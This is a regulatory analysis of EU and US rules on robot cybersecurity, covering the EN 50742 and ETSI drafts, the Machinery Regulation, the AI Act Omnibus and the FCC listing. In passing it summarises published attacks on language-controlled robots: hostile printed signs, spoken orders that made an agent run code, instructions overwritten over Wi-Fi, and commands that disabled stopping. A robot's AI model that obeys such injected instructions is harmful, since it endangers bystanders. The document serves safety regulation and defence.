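### EN 50742 and the meaning of corruption

CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical equipment, is developing EN 50742 to support the EU's new machinery law. The final draft was still in its formal vote on 5 October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. The law applies from 20 January 2027, so makers will have little time to work with the final text before then. A December 2025 draft, available from iTeh Standards, shows the standard's approach, although the version in the vote may differ.

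The maker first identifies the machine's hazards in an ordinary risk assessment, then looks for threats that could lead to them. The maker judges these threats by how easily an attack could succeed, given the attacker's abilities, the opportunity and the machine's exposure. The chance that somebody will choose to attack a particular machine is left out because the draft treats it as unpredictable. Each safety function then gets a safety-related security level, or SRSL, from 0 to 3.

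| SRSL | Typical use | Proof of identity | Checks on input data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safety function with no outside connection | None | None |
| 1 | An attack could succeed only in very specific circumstances | People, programs and devices | Within defined limits |
| 2 | An attack has a reasonable chance | People, programs and devices | Also syntax, semantics, format and data type |
| 3 | An attack is likely or almost certain, as on the internet | Each person, program and device individually | Strict checks that also consider context |

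In some cases, the maker can choose one level lower if the possible injury is reversible. Higher levels also require stronger software protection. At level 3, the machine must verify its software cryptographically at startup and periodically while running, and must reject modified or replayed messages.

These rules would have addressed much of what went wrong with Unitree's Bluetooth connection if it could affect a safety function. Safety functions that are completely isolated get level 0 and no extra requirements. A separate clause still requires the maker to protect every accessible interface that can affect the machine's safety, and a connection that lets a stranger swing a humanoid's arms would be hard to exclude.

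The draft mostly does not cover a spoken order, such as a request for a knife, because of how it defines two terms. It defines corruption as an accidental or illegitimate modification of machine data that could create a dangerous situation. A modification must come from an "intervention", which changes software or data, and the draft excludes "normal operational changes to variables, such as opening a safety gate". Asking for a knife seems to be a normal operational change, since it starts a task without changing the software or settings. The rule that interventions need authorisation would therefore not apply.

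Some sentences given to a robot would count as interventions under the draft. The one used in Shanghai plainly would, because it led the robot's language agent to run the researchers' code. The draft's list of interventions to record also includes changes to human-machine interface settings that can create hazards, so replacing a model's standing instructions, as researchers did on the Reachy Mini, might count on a robot that could hurt someone.

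From level 2 up, the draft requires a check of "semantics" for safety functions and the interfaces connected to them, but it gives no method for judging the meaning of an order. Such a check could reject a speed limit of minus three, but not "bring me the knife", which is a valid request with a clear meaning.

A more basic problem is the draft's premise that "vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards". This is reasonable for a packaging machine, because an engineer can list its dangerous movements in advance. For a home robot, it holds only if the original risk assessment covered every object someone might ask the robot to pick up and every person the robot might hand it to. If nobody considered the robot handing a knife to a visitor, the threat assessment will omit that hazard too, because it starts from the hazards already identified.

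Whether the draft covers a robot's language model also depends on where the model runs, because the draft covers a machine's interfaces with outside systems but not those systems. 1X's NEO, for example, processes speech off the robot, so its connection to the language model would be within scope but the model would not.

The draft requires the machine to automatically log changes to safety software and safety settings, keep each record for at least five years, protect the log from tampering and record any deletion of it. This would help investigators tell a hacked robot from a faulty one. But the log would not have to show who asked for the knife, since no safety software or setting changed.

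A maker can instead follow selected parts of IEC 62443, mostly at level 2. These parts include the requirement to identify human users, but again only for safety functions. They have no confidentiality requirements, so the status reports that Unitree's G1 sends to outside servers wouldn't violate them. Level 2 may seem too low for attacks that took expert researchers months to develop. But once the researchers publish a working attack, someone with general skills can repeat it, so a maker can't assume that the level it chose at launch will remain adequate.

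### Passwords, updates and household devices

ETSI EN 303 645, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, sets baseline security requirements for consumer devices that connect to a network. Its open-ended list of examples includes smart speakers, cameras, toys and washing machines. Robots aren't listed, but a home robot on the owner's Wi-Fi fits the description.

The standard's best-known rule bans universal default passwords. Others cover vulnerability reports, software updates, key storage and secure communications. Together they address most of the weaknesses that researchers found in home robots, including the missing log-in on the Reachy Mini's control panel. Another rule covers checking input data, but a harmful command in ordinary English can pass such a check because it isn't malformed.

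EN 18031 sets similar requirements for radio equipment, which includes any robot with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. *EN 18031-1:2024* (2024) applies to equipment that can communicate over the internet and includes requirements for access control and authentication. *EN 18031-2:2024* (2024) adds childcare equipment, toys and wearables, and covers password strength, protection against repeated guessing, and secure updates.

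Part 2 also has controls for parents and guardians, so the committee did consider that two people in one home may need different rights. But the access rules in EN 18031 protect things like network functions, security settings and personal data, not the movement of a robot's arm. They would apply if a stranger used Bluetooth to change the robot's Wi-Fi settings, but not if a stranger asked it for a knife.

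### Prompt injection in the AI standard

ETSI EN 304 223 is the standard that deals most directly with language models. It sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to disposal, organised under 13 principles. It lists indirect prompt injection among the risks particular to AI. In this attack, the hostile instruction is contained in something the model reads, such as a web page or a printed sign.

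Developers must assess such threats, check inputs and test the system's security before release. They must also limit the AI's permissions on other systems to what its function requires. That last rule is probably the most useful for robots, because it could keep a language agent from running arbitrary programs or switching off obstacle avoidance.

The standard protects models, data and the computers they run on. It has no requirements for force, speed or distance, and it sets no maximum success rate for prompt injection. A developer could report having tested for prompt injection after trying either 20 hostile signs or 4,000.

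The knife request isn't prompt injection, because the model received an ordinary command from the wrong person.

### Two documents that consider the speaker

ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things; Requirements for Smart Voice-controlled Device* (2024) extends the consumer baseline to devices with a built-in voice assistant. It excludes industrial and in-vehicle assistants, but its definition would fit a talking home robot.

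One mandatory provision requires the device to respond only to human voices and to filter out hidden voice commands, which the device can recognize but people cannot understand. These include the inaudible commands that researchers used against voice assistants in 2017. The provision would not block a visitor's spoken command in the knife example, because the visitor's voice is human and audible.

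Under another provision, users should be able to switch on voice recognition, which should then prevent "any undesired users from waking up and using the device". Blocking a voice at this stage keeps the words from reaching the language model, as Steinberg and Gal recommended.

This provision is only a recommendation, so a maker can ignore it and still comply with the standard if it records a justification. Permission under the provision is all or nothing, so a guest who may ask the robot for music may also ask it for anything else. The provision has no exception that would let a stranger stop the robot by shouting "stop".

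Under a smaller provision in the same document, if the network fails before the device can pass on a voice command, the device must not silently send the command once the connection returns. This is a convenience for a lamp but would be more valuable for robots, because someone could be standing in the way of a robot arm when it carries out a command ten minutes late.

ETSI's draft standard, *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), goes further. It is one of 17 standards that ETSI put forward for approval in August 2026 to support the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The only standard published for that law so far came out on 18 November and contains general principles (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). Standards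 for specific products will follow.

The draft covers internet-connected products that process spoken or written requests and respond by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices in the home. A robot that turns on the lights when asked seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a robot that only moves its own arms does, although the draft's definitions include assistants that act physically on their surroundings.

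The main rule concerns any "function whose use can cause harm", which includes functions that can affect people's safety. The assistant must control access to such functions, and the draft counts a microphone as one of the interfaces through which people use them. How strictly it must check identity depends on the possible harm, the route and the place:

| Route | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
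|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in a private home | None | Basic | Normal |
| Speech in an area shared by several flats | Basic | Normal | Enhanced |
| Bluetooth | Normal | Normal | Enhanced |
| Internet | Normal | Enhanced | Enhanced |

The rows for speech are based on the assumption that the speaker is near the robot but not right beside it. If an assessor decided that a person had to be physically at the robot to use its microphone, as with a keypad, the medium-impact check would no longer be required in a private home.

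Both strangers therefore face a check, at least for functions with a medium or high impact. Bluetooth always requires one. The draft sets the lightest requirements for speech in a private home because it assumes that the owner or trusted people control who comes in. That assumption is reasonable for burglars, but less so for dinner guests, children's friends or a voice on the television.

A maker can also avoid the check, because authentication is mandatory only where the product's own policy restricts what people may do. The draft requires that policy to grant no more permissions than the intended purpose needs, but a note allows a product to treat all users alike if its purpose justifies this. A "user" is any person who interacts directly with the assistant, including the guest. A maker could say that its robot is meant to serve everyone in the house, and the guest would then have permission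 to ask for the knife.

If the maker does restrict access, the draft offers ways to measure how well the check works. For a PIN, it calculates the chance that somebody guesses correctly within a given time. In its example, an attacker gets three tries at three seconds each, followed by an hour's wait. That allows about 72 tries a day against 10,000 possible PINs:

72 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.7% a day

For checks based on a person's body or voice, the draft uses the false acceptance rate, which is how often the system mistakes an unknown person for a known one. If a voice recogniser wrongly accepts one attempt in 100, and the attempts are independent, a stranger has about an even chance of getting through in 72 attempts. In practice, a voice that fails once will often fail again, but an error rate that sounds low may still be too high for this purpose. An hour's lockout after three failures would also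 be impractical in a noisy kitchen.

The draft includes protection against replay, the reuse of a captured proof of identity, at "normal" strength and above. For a voice check, that would have to cover a recording of the owner. The draft does not include this protection at "basic" strength, which is all that speech in a private home needs for medium-impact functions.

Text in view of the camera remains a problem. Under the draft, a camera counts as an interface and the surroundings can trigger a function, but a sign has no identity to check, so the remaining protection is the rules on input. These require the assistant to reject data that doesn't match an expected pattern and, where this can't prevent harm, to remove the dangerous parts. This works for database commands, which have a fixed syntax, but nobody has a comparable pattern for harmful English or false warnings. The draft's protection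 against overload won't stop false warnings either, because it discards messages from a source that sends too many, and a false warning can work the first time.

### Proof of identity and authority to give orders

Authentication establishes who or what sent a message. Authority is a separate matter and depends on more than the sender. For a home robot, a full rule would need at least four pieces of information:

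allowed(*speaker*, *action*, *object*, *situation*)

The owner may ask for a knife while cooking, and a guest may ask for a cup. Anyone may say "stop" if the robot can stop safely. A child may not ask for the knife or the stove, even if the robot recognises the child's voice perfectly.

The standards already contain parts of such a rule. At its highest level, the EN 50742 draft requires specific privileges for different people or roles, but only for interventions. ETSI's assistant draft applies access control to ordinary use and ranks functions by the harm they can do. Under IEC 62443, access controls must not interfere with essential functions, which for a machine include its safety functions, and this principle would support letting a stranger stop the robot.

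ETSI's draft assigns an impact class to a function without accounting for the object involved. For a robot with ready-made skills, "fetch" is one function whether the object is a cup or a knife. The maker could put the whole skill in a high class, which would make guests prove their identity to get a cup, or in a low class, which would let them get a knife without doing so. Splitting the skill by object would work well, but the draft doesn't require it.

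None of these documents contains a test for what a robot does with a sentence after accepting it. A laboratory could use the draft's false acceptance rate to measure how often a robot mistakes a stranger for its owner. But it would have no pass mark for how often the planner obeys a printed sign, halts at a false warning or agrees to a disguised request, although researchers have already measured versions of the first two.

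## European Union law for connected robots with AI

EU law requires more of robots than its supporting standards do, so a maker can follow every published standard and still break the law if its robot hands a knife to the wrong person. Five laws matter most. The Machinery Regulation aims to prevent injury. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Radio Equipment Directive deal mainly with network security, the AI Act covers AI systems that lawmakers consider risky, and the Product Liability Directive determines who pays after an accident.

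### A machine or a household appliance

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Later amendments have not changed that date. The regulation defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system not powered by human or animal effort. This definition fits almost any robot.

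The regulation does not apply to household appliances intended for domestic use if EU law on electrical safety or radio equipment covers them. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives a Wi-Fi washing machine as an example. The regulation does not define "household appliance". The European Commission's guide to the outgoing directive describes appliances as equipment for housekeeping tasks such as washing, cleaning and cooking. People buy home humanoids for much the same work.

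If a home humanoid counts as an appliance, like a washing machine, the machinery rules on malicious attacks and on talking to people do not apply to it. The Radio Equipment Directive would still require it to be safe, but only in general terms. The wording of the law leaves open whether a humanoid is an appliance, but an authority would have good reason to decide that it is not, because it can walk up to someone while holding a knife.

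At least one humanoid maker has accepted the machinery rules. In September 2025, before the new regulation applied, AiMOGA Robotics announced that its Mornine humanoid had certificates under both machinery and radio law (Francis, 2025, *AiMOGA humanoid robot becomes first to achieve European certification*).

The regulation also excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes. Because this exclusion depends on a machine's design, an ordinary robot dog stays within the regulation even if a police force buys it. The exclusion in the ISO 13482 draft depends on use instead.

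### Corruption and malicious attempts

Under Section 1.1.9 of the regulation's safety requirements, connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that the robot needs to meet the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The robot must also show which software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not.

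These duties fit the case of the Bluetooth attacker well. Read broadly, they may also cover a language model in the cloud, because the server that runs it is a remote device that communicates with the robot. The maker would then have to ensure that a bad plan from the server could not create a hazard. The EN 50742 draft, by contrast, extends only as far as the robot's connection to the server.

A guest who asks a robot for a knife doesn't corrupt its software or data, so Section 1.2.1 is more useful for language input. It requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This wording isn't limited to software, data or networks, so it covers both a forged Bluetooth message and a printed sign that makes a robot run at somebody. Researchers have published such attacks, so a manufacturer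 would have difficulty arguing that they were unforeseeable. Section 1.2.1 is the clearest basis in EU law for a duty to protect robots against hostile language.

Makers can't avoid the explicit requirement about malicious attempts by arguing that attacking someone with a robot is unlawful. Under another recital, a machine fails the requirements only in conditions that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". But a recital can't cancel an explicit requirement, and under a different recital, makers are expected to take proportionate measures against malicious third parties.

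A guest who asks a talking robot to fetch something may have no malicious intent, and may not be a third party either, since the regulation counts anyone who operates a machine as an operator. In that case, the relevant rule covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the instructions don't intend but that may result from readily predictable behaviour. The guest's request is very predictable, so the maker's risk assessment should include it, and the maker must reduce the risk if it is too high. The regulation lets the maker decide how.

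Several other rules in section 1.2.1 match problems that researchers have found:

- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation. A spoken order that turns off obstacle avoidance could break this rule even if the maker never classed obstacle avoidance as a safety function.
- Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. In the Black Hat demonstration, earlier speech could make a robot dog ignore later commands.
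- An autonomous machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. This is a real limit for an arm that sorts parcels. For a humanoid whose defined task is household chores, fetching a knife is well within it.

The regulation also requires a log of interventions and safety software versions, which must cover five years after each software upload. The log is only for proving compliance when an authority asks, so someone the robot has injured would need another way to obtain it.

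### Speaking to the machine

The regulation mentions spoken words in only one safety requirement, in its section on ergonomics. Where relevant, a self-evolving, autonomous machine must respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example in words or gestures. It must also tell its operators in a comprehensible way what it is going to do and why.

The section is meant to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, and it contains no rule on whom the robot should obey. The duty to announce actions could still help, because a robot that says it is bringing the visitor a knife gives an owner within earshot a chance to object.

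The rules on control devices may have more effect. If one control can trigger several actions, the machine must clearly display the action it is about to take and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. A microphone is an extreme case of such a control. Where a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except their stop controls. Applied to speech, this rule would let anyone stop the robot but let only one person at a time give it other orders, which is close to the design the experiments suggested.

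Other rules in the same section are written for physical controls such as buttons and levers. They require controls to be clearly visible and identifiable, which a microphone behind a grille is not. A maker could argue, as under ISO 10218, that a listening robot is already in automatic mode and that speech is just data. That argument helps the maker less here, because the regulation lets a machine in automatic mode start by itself only if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. The emergency stop must also have a visible, quickly accessible control, so a spoken "stop" can supplement that control but not replace it.

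### When an outside body must check the AI

Makers of most robots may assess their own products. The regulation requires an outside assessment for systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving", whether sold separately or built into a machine. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) treats self-evolving behaviour and robot autonomy as central to the new regulation. Whether a language model that plans tasks needs an outside assessment depends on whether its behaviour is self-evolving and whether it performs a safety function.

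A recital exempts software that is incapable of learning or evolving and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A language model whose weights stay fixed after sale arguably can't learn, but it isn't programmed to carry out only certain functions, so it meets at most one of the two conditions. The recitals cite dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment, and these apply to a fixed model too. A robot that remembers its users or retrains on its own experience is easier to classify as self-evolving. The Commission's guide to the regulation may help clarify the exemption. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, expects the guide in the fourth quarter of 2026 and lists draft chapters dated 18 October.

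Under the regulation, a safety function has to serve a protective measure. An ordinary planner can cause danger, but its purpose is to get work done, not to protect people, so it doesn't need an outside assessment.

An outside body must assess a robot's AI model if the maker relies on the model for protection and it counts as self-evolving. For example, if the risk assessment for a kitchen robot counts the model's refusal to hand knives to children as a protective measure, that refusal is a safety function. The same rule applies to a learned voice recogniser that keeps strangers from using the robot's dangerous skills.

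This gives makers a reason to describe such features as conveniences. They would still have to reduce the risk another way, and a safety controller that measures only speed and distance can't recognise a knife. An assessment may also cost less than makers fear. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, the forum of the outside assessors, advises in its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) that only the embedded learning system needs assessment, not the whole machine.

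The regulation also covers changes made after sale, such as replacing the language model. The original risk assessment must cover software updates that the maker foresees. If an unplanned change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine then needs new guards or protective devices, whoever made the change takes on the duties of a manufacturer. Private owners who modify their own machines are exempt. A maker that expects to replace its language model every few months should therefore decide at the start what all future models will be forbidden to do.

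If a machine meets all the requirements but still presents a risk, a national authority can order the maker to remove the risk, withdraw the machine from sale or recall it, whatever risks the maker assessed. For example, if a robot handed knives to young children, the authority could act without waiting for a standard on speech.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, makers must assess their products' cybersecurity risks, including the effects on users' health and safety. They must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and protect them against unauthorised access. They must provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

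The act treats a maker's own cloud service as part of the product if the product needs it to perform a function. If 1X runs the service that interprets speech for NEO, that service falls under the act. A cloud service like SharkNinja's, whose excessive permissions exposed other people's vacuums, would too. A general language model that a robot maker rents from another company is probably outside this definition, although the maker must still assess the risk of relying on it.

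Under the act as adopted in 2024, reporting duties apply earlier, from 11 September 2026, and cover products already on the market. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month after the fuller notification.

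A flaw is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Most of the robot flaws described earlier would not have triggered a report, because researchers found them on their own robots and nobody documented a real attack. The hijacking of Ecovacs vacuums probably would have triggered one if the reporting duty had existed and the attacks had happened in the EU.

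It is less certain whether a model that obeys a hostile sign has a "vulnerability". The act's definition covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines cyber threats to include actions that could harm a system's users or other people. That seems broad enough to include putting up a hostile sign. Whether a model that obeys a guest has a vulnerability depends on whether the robot's access policy lets guests make requests, as in the draft ETSI standard on home assistants.

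The act sets stricter rules for a class of "important" products, which includes general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes and internet-connected toys that speak or film. The maker of a product in this class may assess it without an outside body only by fully applying harmonised standards or certain alternatives.

A talking robot falls into this class if its core function is to be a home assistant, and building an assistant into a larger product is not enough by itself. A talking desktop robot that plays music and controls the lights probably qualifies, but a humanoid that mainly folds laundry probably doesn't, even if it runs the same assistant software. The class may therefore leave out robots that could do more physical harm than the ones it covers.

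### Radio security and product liability

Until the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, the Radio Equipment Directive provides some security rules. Since 1 August 2025, internet-connected radio equipment has had to avoid harming the network and protect personal data. Equipment that can transfer money must also protect against fraud. EN 18031 is the standard for these duties.

A robot that sends conversations to a server without checking the server's identity would be hard to reconcile with the data rule. None of the three duties concerns a robot's movements. The Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) reported that on 11 December 2027, the day the Cyber Resilience Act takes over, the Commission will repeal the delegated regulation that contains these duties. The Commission issued the repealing act on 29 April 2026, according to CAICT's *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing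 the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30*.

The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. When judging whether a robot was defective, a court must consider its foreseeable use, its ability to learn and the safety-related cybersecurity rules that apply to it. If a third party contributes to the damage, for example a hacker who exploits a defect in the robot, the victim can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that liability might also extend to data annotators, algorithm trainers and component suppliers.

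This directive fills some gaps in the safety laws. It covers damaged or destroyed private property, such as belongings that a robot throws away. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which may give an injured person access to logs. If the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. But liability only begins after someone is harmed, and it protects others only if the prospect of paying makes manufacturers more careful.

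### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These duties include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. The Act's cybersecurity rule for such systems requires, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It therefore comes closer to addressing MuTRAP's hidden triggers and CHAI's printed signs than anything in the Machinery Regulation.

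The act originally applied two tests to AI in products. The AI had to be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and the product had to need an outside safety assessment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, keeps both tests but changes their consequences for machinery. It took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

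AI in machinery can still be high-risk, but the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a type of secondary law that it adopts unless Parliament or the Council objects. Those acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also changes the definition of a safety component. A component performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that a product uses solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, automation or convenience no longer qualifies.

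Under the AI Act, however, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if it is sold as a convenience. A planner that confuses a knife with a cup could hurt somebody, so it may well be a safety component. It is less clear that a planner has failed when it correctly interprets a stranger's command and carries it out.

Even if the planner is a safety component, it is high-risk only if it also needs an outside assessment. An ordinary planner doesn't need one under the Machinery Regulation because it doesn't ensure a safety function, so it is not high-risk and the future delegated acts won't cover it. The answer could differ for a robot that also has a learned system for detecting people, since that system does need an outside assessment. The machinery rules require the assessment "in respect only of those systems", which suggests that the planner still isn't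 high-risk, though someone could argue that it is.

So from 20 January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, a period of up to about 18 months, a language-controlled robot that counts as machinery faces this combination of rules:

- The Machinery Regulation applies in full, including its sections on corruption and malicious attempts, but has no detailed requirements for high-risk AI.
- Makers of high-risk AI may follow the AI Act's harmonised standards, once they exist, and get a presumption of conformity under machinery law.
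- The AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, unless this is obvious. The Omnibus limits the act for high-risk AI in machinery, so it leaves this duty in place for an ordinary planner.
- Companies that supply general-purpose AI models have their own duties under the AI Act, whether or not the models end up in robots.

From 2 December 2027, a robot that infers people's emotions from their voices could be high-risk on a separate ground. The machinery carve-out doesn't affect that rule.

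### Toys, medical robots and radio equipment

Toys, medical devices and radio equipment stay under the AI Act's direct high-risk regime, with the same starting date of 2 August 2028. Under the Omnibus, machinery doesn't return to that regime just because it contains a radio, as nearly every networked robot does. An outside assessment doesn't count towards the high-risk test if the product needs it solely because of risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

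The same provision matters for a home humanoid that falls outside the Machinery Regulation because it counts as an appliance. Radio law would then cover the robot, and makers may assess general safety under that law themselves. The robot's AI would therefore probably never be classed as high-risk for being a safety component.

| Robot | Main safety law | Duties if its AI is high-risk | Cyber Resilience Act |
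|---|---|---|---|
| Factory or service robot | Machinery Regulation | Through machinery law, by 2 August 2028 | Applies |
| Home humanoid, if an appliance | Radio Equipment Directive | Directly under the AI Act, but unlikely to qualify | Applies |
| Talking toy robot | Toy safety law | Directly under the AI Act, from 2 August 2028 | Stricter class, if connected to the internet |
| Surgical robot | Medical device law | Directly under the AI Act, from 2 August 2028 | Does not apply |

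The surgical robot is the most likely of the four to have high-risk AI, because most medical devices above the lowest risk class already need an outside assessment. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices because medical device law has its own security requirements.

### The dispute over machinery

The carve-out was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had hoped to finish in late April 2026, but disagreement over the AI Act's list of product laws delayed them. The machinery amendment came at short notice, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standards work.

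Supporters argued that applying the AI Act on top of machinery law would duplicate regulation and slow innovation. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, gives the example of a machine with an AI anti-collision system. If both laws applied, its maker might have to assess the AI under one and then the complete machine, including the same AI, under the other. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the duties without eliminating them.

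The duplication may have been smaller than this suggests. Before the Omnibus, the assessors' forum had advised that a body approved for machinery could also check the AI Act's requirements, without full approval under that Act. A maker would still have had to meet two sets of requirements, but could have used one assessor for both.

The argument against the carve-out is that machinery could end up with weaker protection than toys or medical devices. The Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and the dates for the two sets of rules match, so machinery will have equivalent protection if the Commission's rules are thorough and on time. If they are late, industrial robots will still lack detailed AI requirements in August 2028, when toys will have them. The Commission must also decide which of the AI Act's requirements are "relevant" to machines.

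The list of duties that the Commission has to carry over omits some that are in the AI Act. One requires an outside supplier of a model to agree in writing to give the maker of a high-risk system the information and technical access the maker needs. Without it, a robot maker that buys its language model would have to negotiate for this. The list also omits the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI, such as employers, who must assign competent people to oversee the system and tell workers about it. Machinery law regulates makers and sellers, so it has no obvious place for either kind of duty.

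On balance, the carve-out matters more for learned systems that detect people than for planners that understand speech, because the planners were mostly outside the high-risk category before the Omnibus and still are.

### Standards that arrive too late

In CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), five European machinery associations asked the Commission to delay section 1.1.9 and the logging rule until 11 December 2027. They argued that harmonised standards would not appear until late 2026, that work on official guidance had also started late, and that makers would have to comply with machinery law and then, less than 11 months later, go through compliance again for the Cyber Resilience Act. An earlier *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) also covered the AI rules.

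The associations put the cost at more than €1 million for each basic machine design. Their breakdown totals €1.33 million, including €1.2 million in salaries for six full-time staff over two years. These are members' estimates, and the letter does not separate the extra cost of complying twice from the cost of complying once, so a delay would save only part of the money.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed a delay. It fears that companies that haven't prepared since the EU announced the regulation wouldn't use the extra time to prepare. It also warns that buyers could hardly tell protected machines from unprotected ones, and that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't fully cover the machinery requirements. The last point is right for robots, because section 1.2.1 covers hazardous situations that can arise without anyone hacking the robot.

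The Commission foresaw no delay and was giving priority to the standards, according to the draft minutes of an April meeting (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). EN 50742 was due for publication that October but was still in its formal vote early in the month. After it is published, the Commission must still cite it in the Official Journal.

How much a late standard hurts a maker depends on the product. A robot outside the regulation's list of higher-risk categories needs no outside assessment, so without a standard its maker must prove compliance in its own way. Safety controllers and person detectors sold as separate products are on the list. Their makers may assess these products themselves only if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement, so a late standard can force them to find an outside assessor. The suppliers of these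 conventional safeguards, which robot makers should be using, therefore have the strongest complaint about the delay.

Older robot standards won't fill the gap. The expert group was reviewing about 670 existing machinery standards for use under the new regulation, and the Commission said it would add restrictions where necessary, particularly for new requirements such as those on AI. An existing standard may therefore give a maker a presumption of conformity for its robot's emergency stop but not for how the robot handles malicious language input.

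The Machinery Regulation has no grace period for models already on sale, so robots that reach the EU market from 20 January 2027 must comply even if earlier units of the same model did not have to. But under the AI Act, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the Act's rules for such systems start to apply can keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design.

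| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | Radio Equipment Directive security rules apply |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act duty to tell people they are dealing with AI applies |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act reporting duties apply |
| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation applies, including its rules on corruption and malicious attempts |
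| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act applies in full; Radio Equipment Directive security rules end |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for AI requirements in machinery law; AI Act high-risk rules apply to toys, medical devices and radio equipment |

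## United States rules and proposals on robot security

The main US decision on robot security depends on where a robot is produced, whereas EU law sets out what a robot must withstand wherever it is built. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic products need FCC authorisation before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it.

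The FCC relied on a risk assessment by a group of executive branch agencies that the White House convened. The group sent the FCC a "national security determination" on 27 July, and the FCC concluded that the law required it to act. According to the notice from the FCC (2026), numbered DA 26-786, the group found two unacceptable risks: a supply chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and national security, and a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure and people's safety. The group warned that attackers could manipulate a robot's data and movements through its network connection, and that hostile actors could use robots to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer the robots".

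### Which robots the listing covers

Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*, an analysis by a law firm, explains the determination's definition. An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that meets all four of these conditions:

- It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator, using commands, sensor data or both.
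- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (about two kilograms), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls navigation, perception, data collection or remote command.

The definition clearly covers humanoids, robot dogs and delivery robots. It excludes drones, connected cars, rail vehicles, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. It also excludes the Reachy Mini Lite, whose standing instructions a stranger could rewrite over Wi-Fi, because that robot stays on a desk.

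Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggests that the FCC may have included robot vacuums by accident. *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes household robots as an intended target, since part of the determination's evidence concerns them. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the FCC has confirmed that the listing covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers that meet the definition.

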